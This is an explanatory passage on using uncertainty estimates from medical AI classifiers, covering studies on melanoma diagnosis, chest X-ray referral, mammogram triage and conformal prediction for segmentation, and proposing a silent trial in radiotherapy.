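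Doctors may pay little attention to a stated uncertainty. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured how confident dermatologists were in their own diagnoses of possible skin cancer. When the dermatologists could see the classifier's certainty, their average confidence was 7.82 when the classifier was confident and 7.69 when it was not. Without that information, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47. The display, which came with explanations of the diagnosis, raised the doctors' confidence even on images where the classifier was unsure.

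### Whether the doctor does better on uncertain cases

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared physicians with a model on chest X-rays of patients with possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model's prediction counted as uncertain if the probability was between 0.357 and 0.643, which was true for 20.8 per cent of the images. On those images, physicians were right 69.8 per cent of the time and the model 59.6 per cent.

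For 1,000 X-rays, referring the 208 uncertain ones would leave about 63 errors among them instead of 84. The clinic would therefore need about ten readings to prevent one error. The uncertainty intervals around the two accuracies overlap.

Conversely, the model did better on the images that physicians were very unsure about. On these images, which made up 5.6 per cent of the total, the model was right 79.4 per cent of the time, against 62.6 per cent for the physicians. Both were unsure about only 1.7 per cent of the images. These results support referral better than the retinal study in which two ophthalmologists did worse than the network. Obtaining them required only ordinary class probabilities.

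### What stands between a study and a clinic

*AI improves mammogram interpretation*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a breast screening strategy that uses AI's uncertainty to divide the reading between software and radiologists. Verboom, one of the researchers, expects that some women could eventually go home without a radiologist looking at their images. She adds that "we're not there yet" and that a prospective trial should measure how much reading time the strategy saves.

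Hospitals also can't easily add uncertainty estimates to software they have already bought. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* notes that its method needs a network's softmax outputs, so it does not work directly with commercial systems. An evidential output would be harder to add, because it requires changing the last layer and retraining the network, which normally only the supplier can do.

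The same paper points out that current acceptance tests for automatic outlines measure how well the outlines agree overall but do not show where the network is uncertain. Before buying, a hospital could ask the supplier for a test that shows this.

None of the medical studies described here reports a silent trial of an evidential network, and they don't establish whether any approved device contains such a network. Radiotherapy would be a practical place for a trial because doctors already outline organs and tumours there. The network could process each new scan while the doctor draws the outline without seeing its result. These outlines would give the hospital independent labels for every patient. It could then count the scans the network flags and the errors it fails to flag, before the uncertainty estimates influence anyone's treatment.
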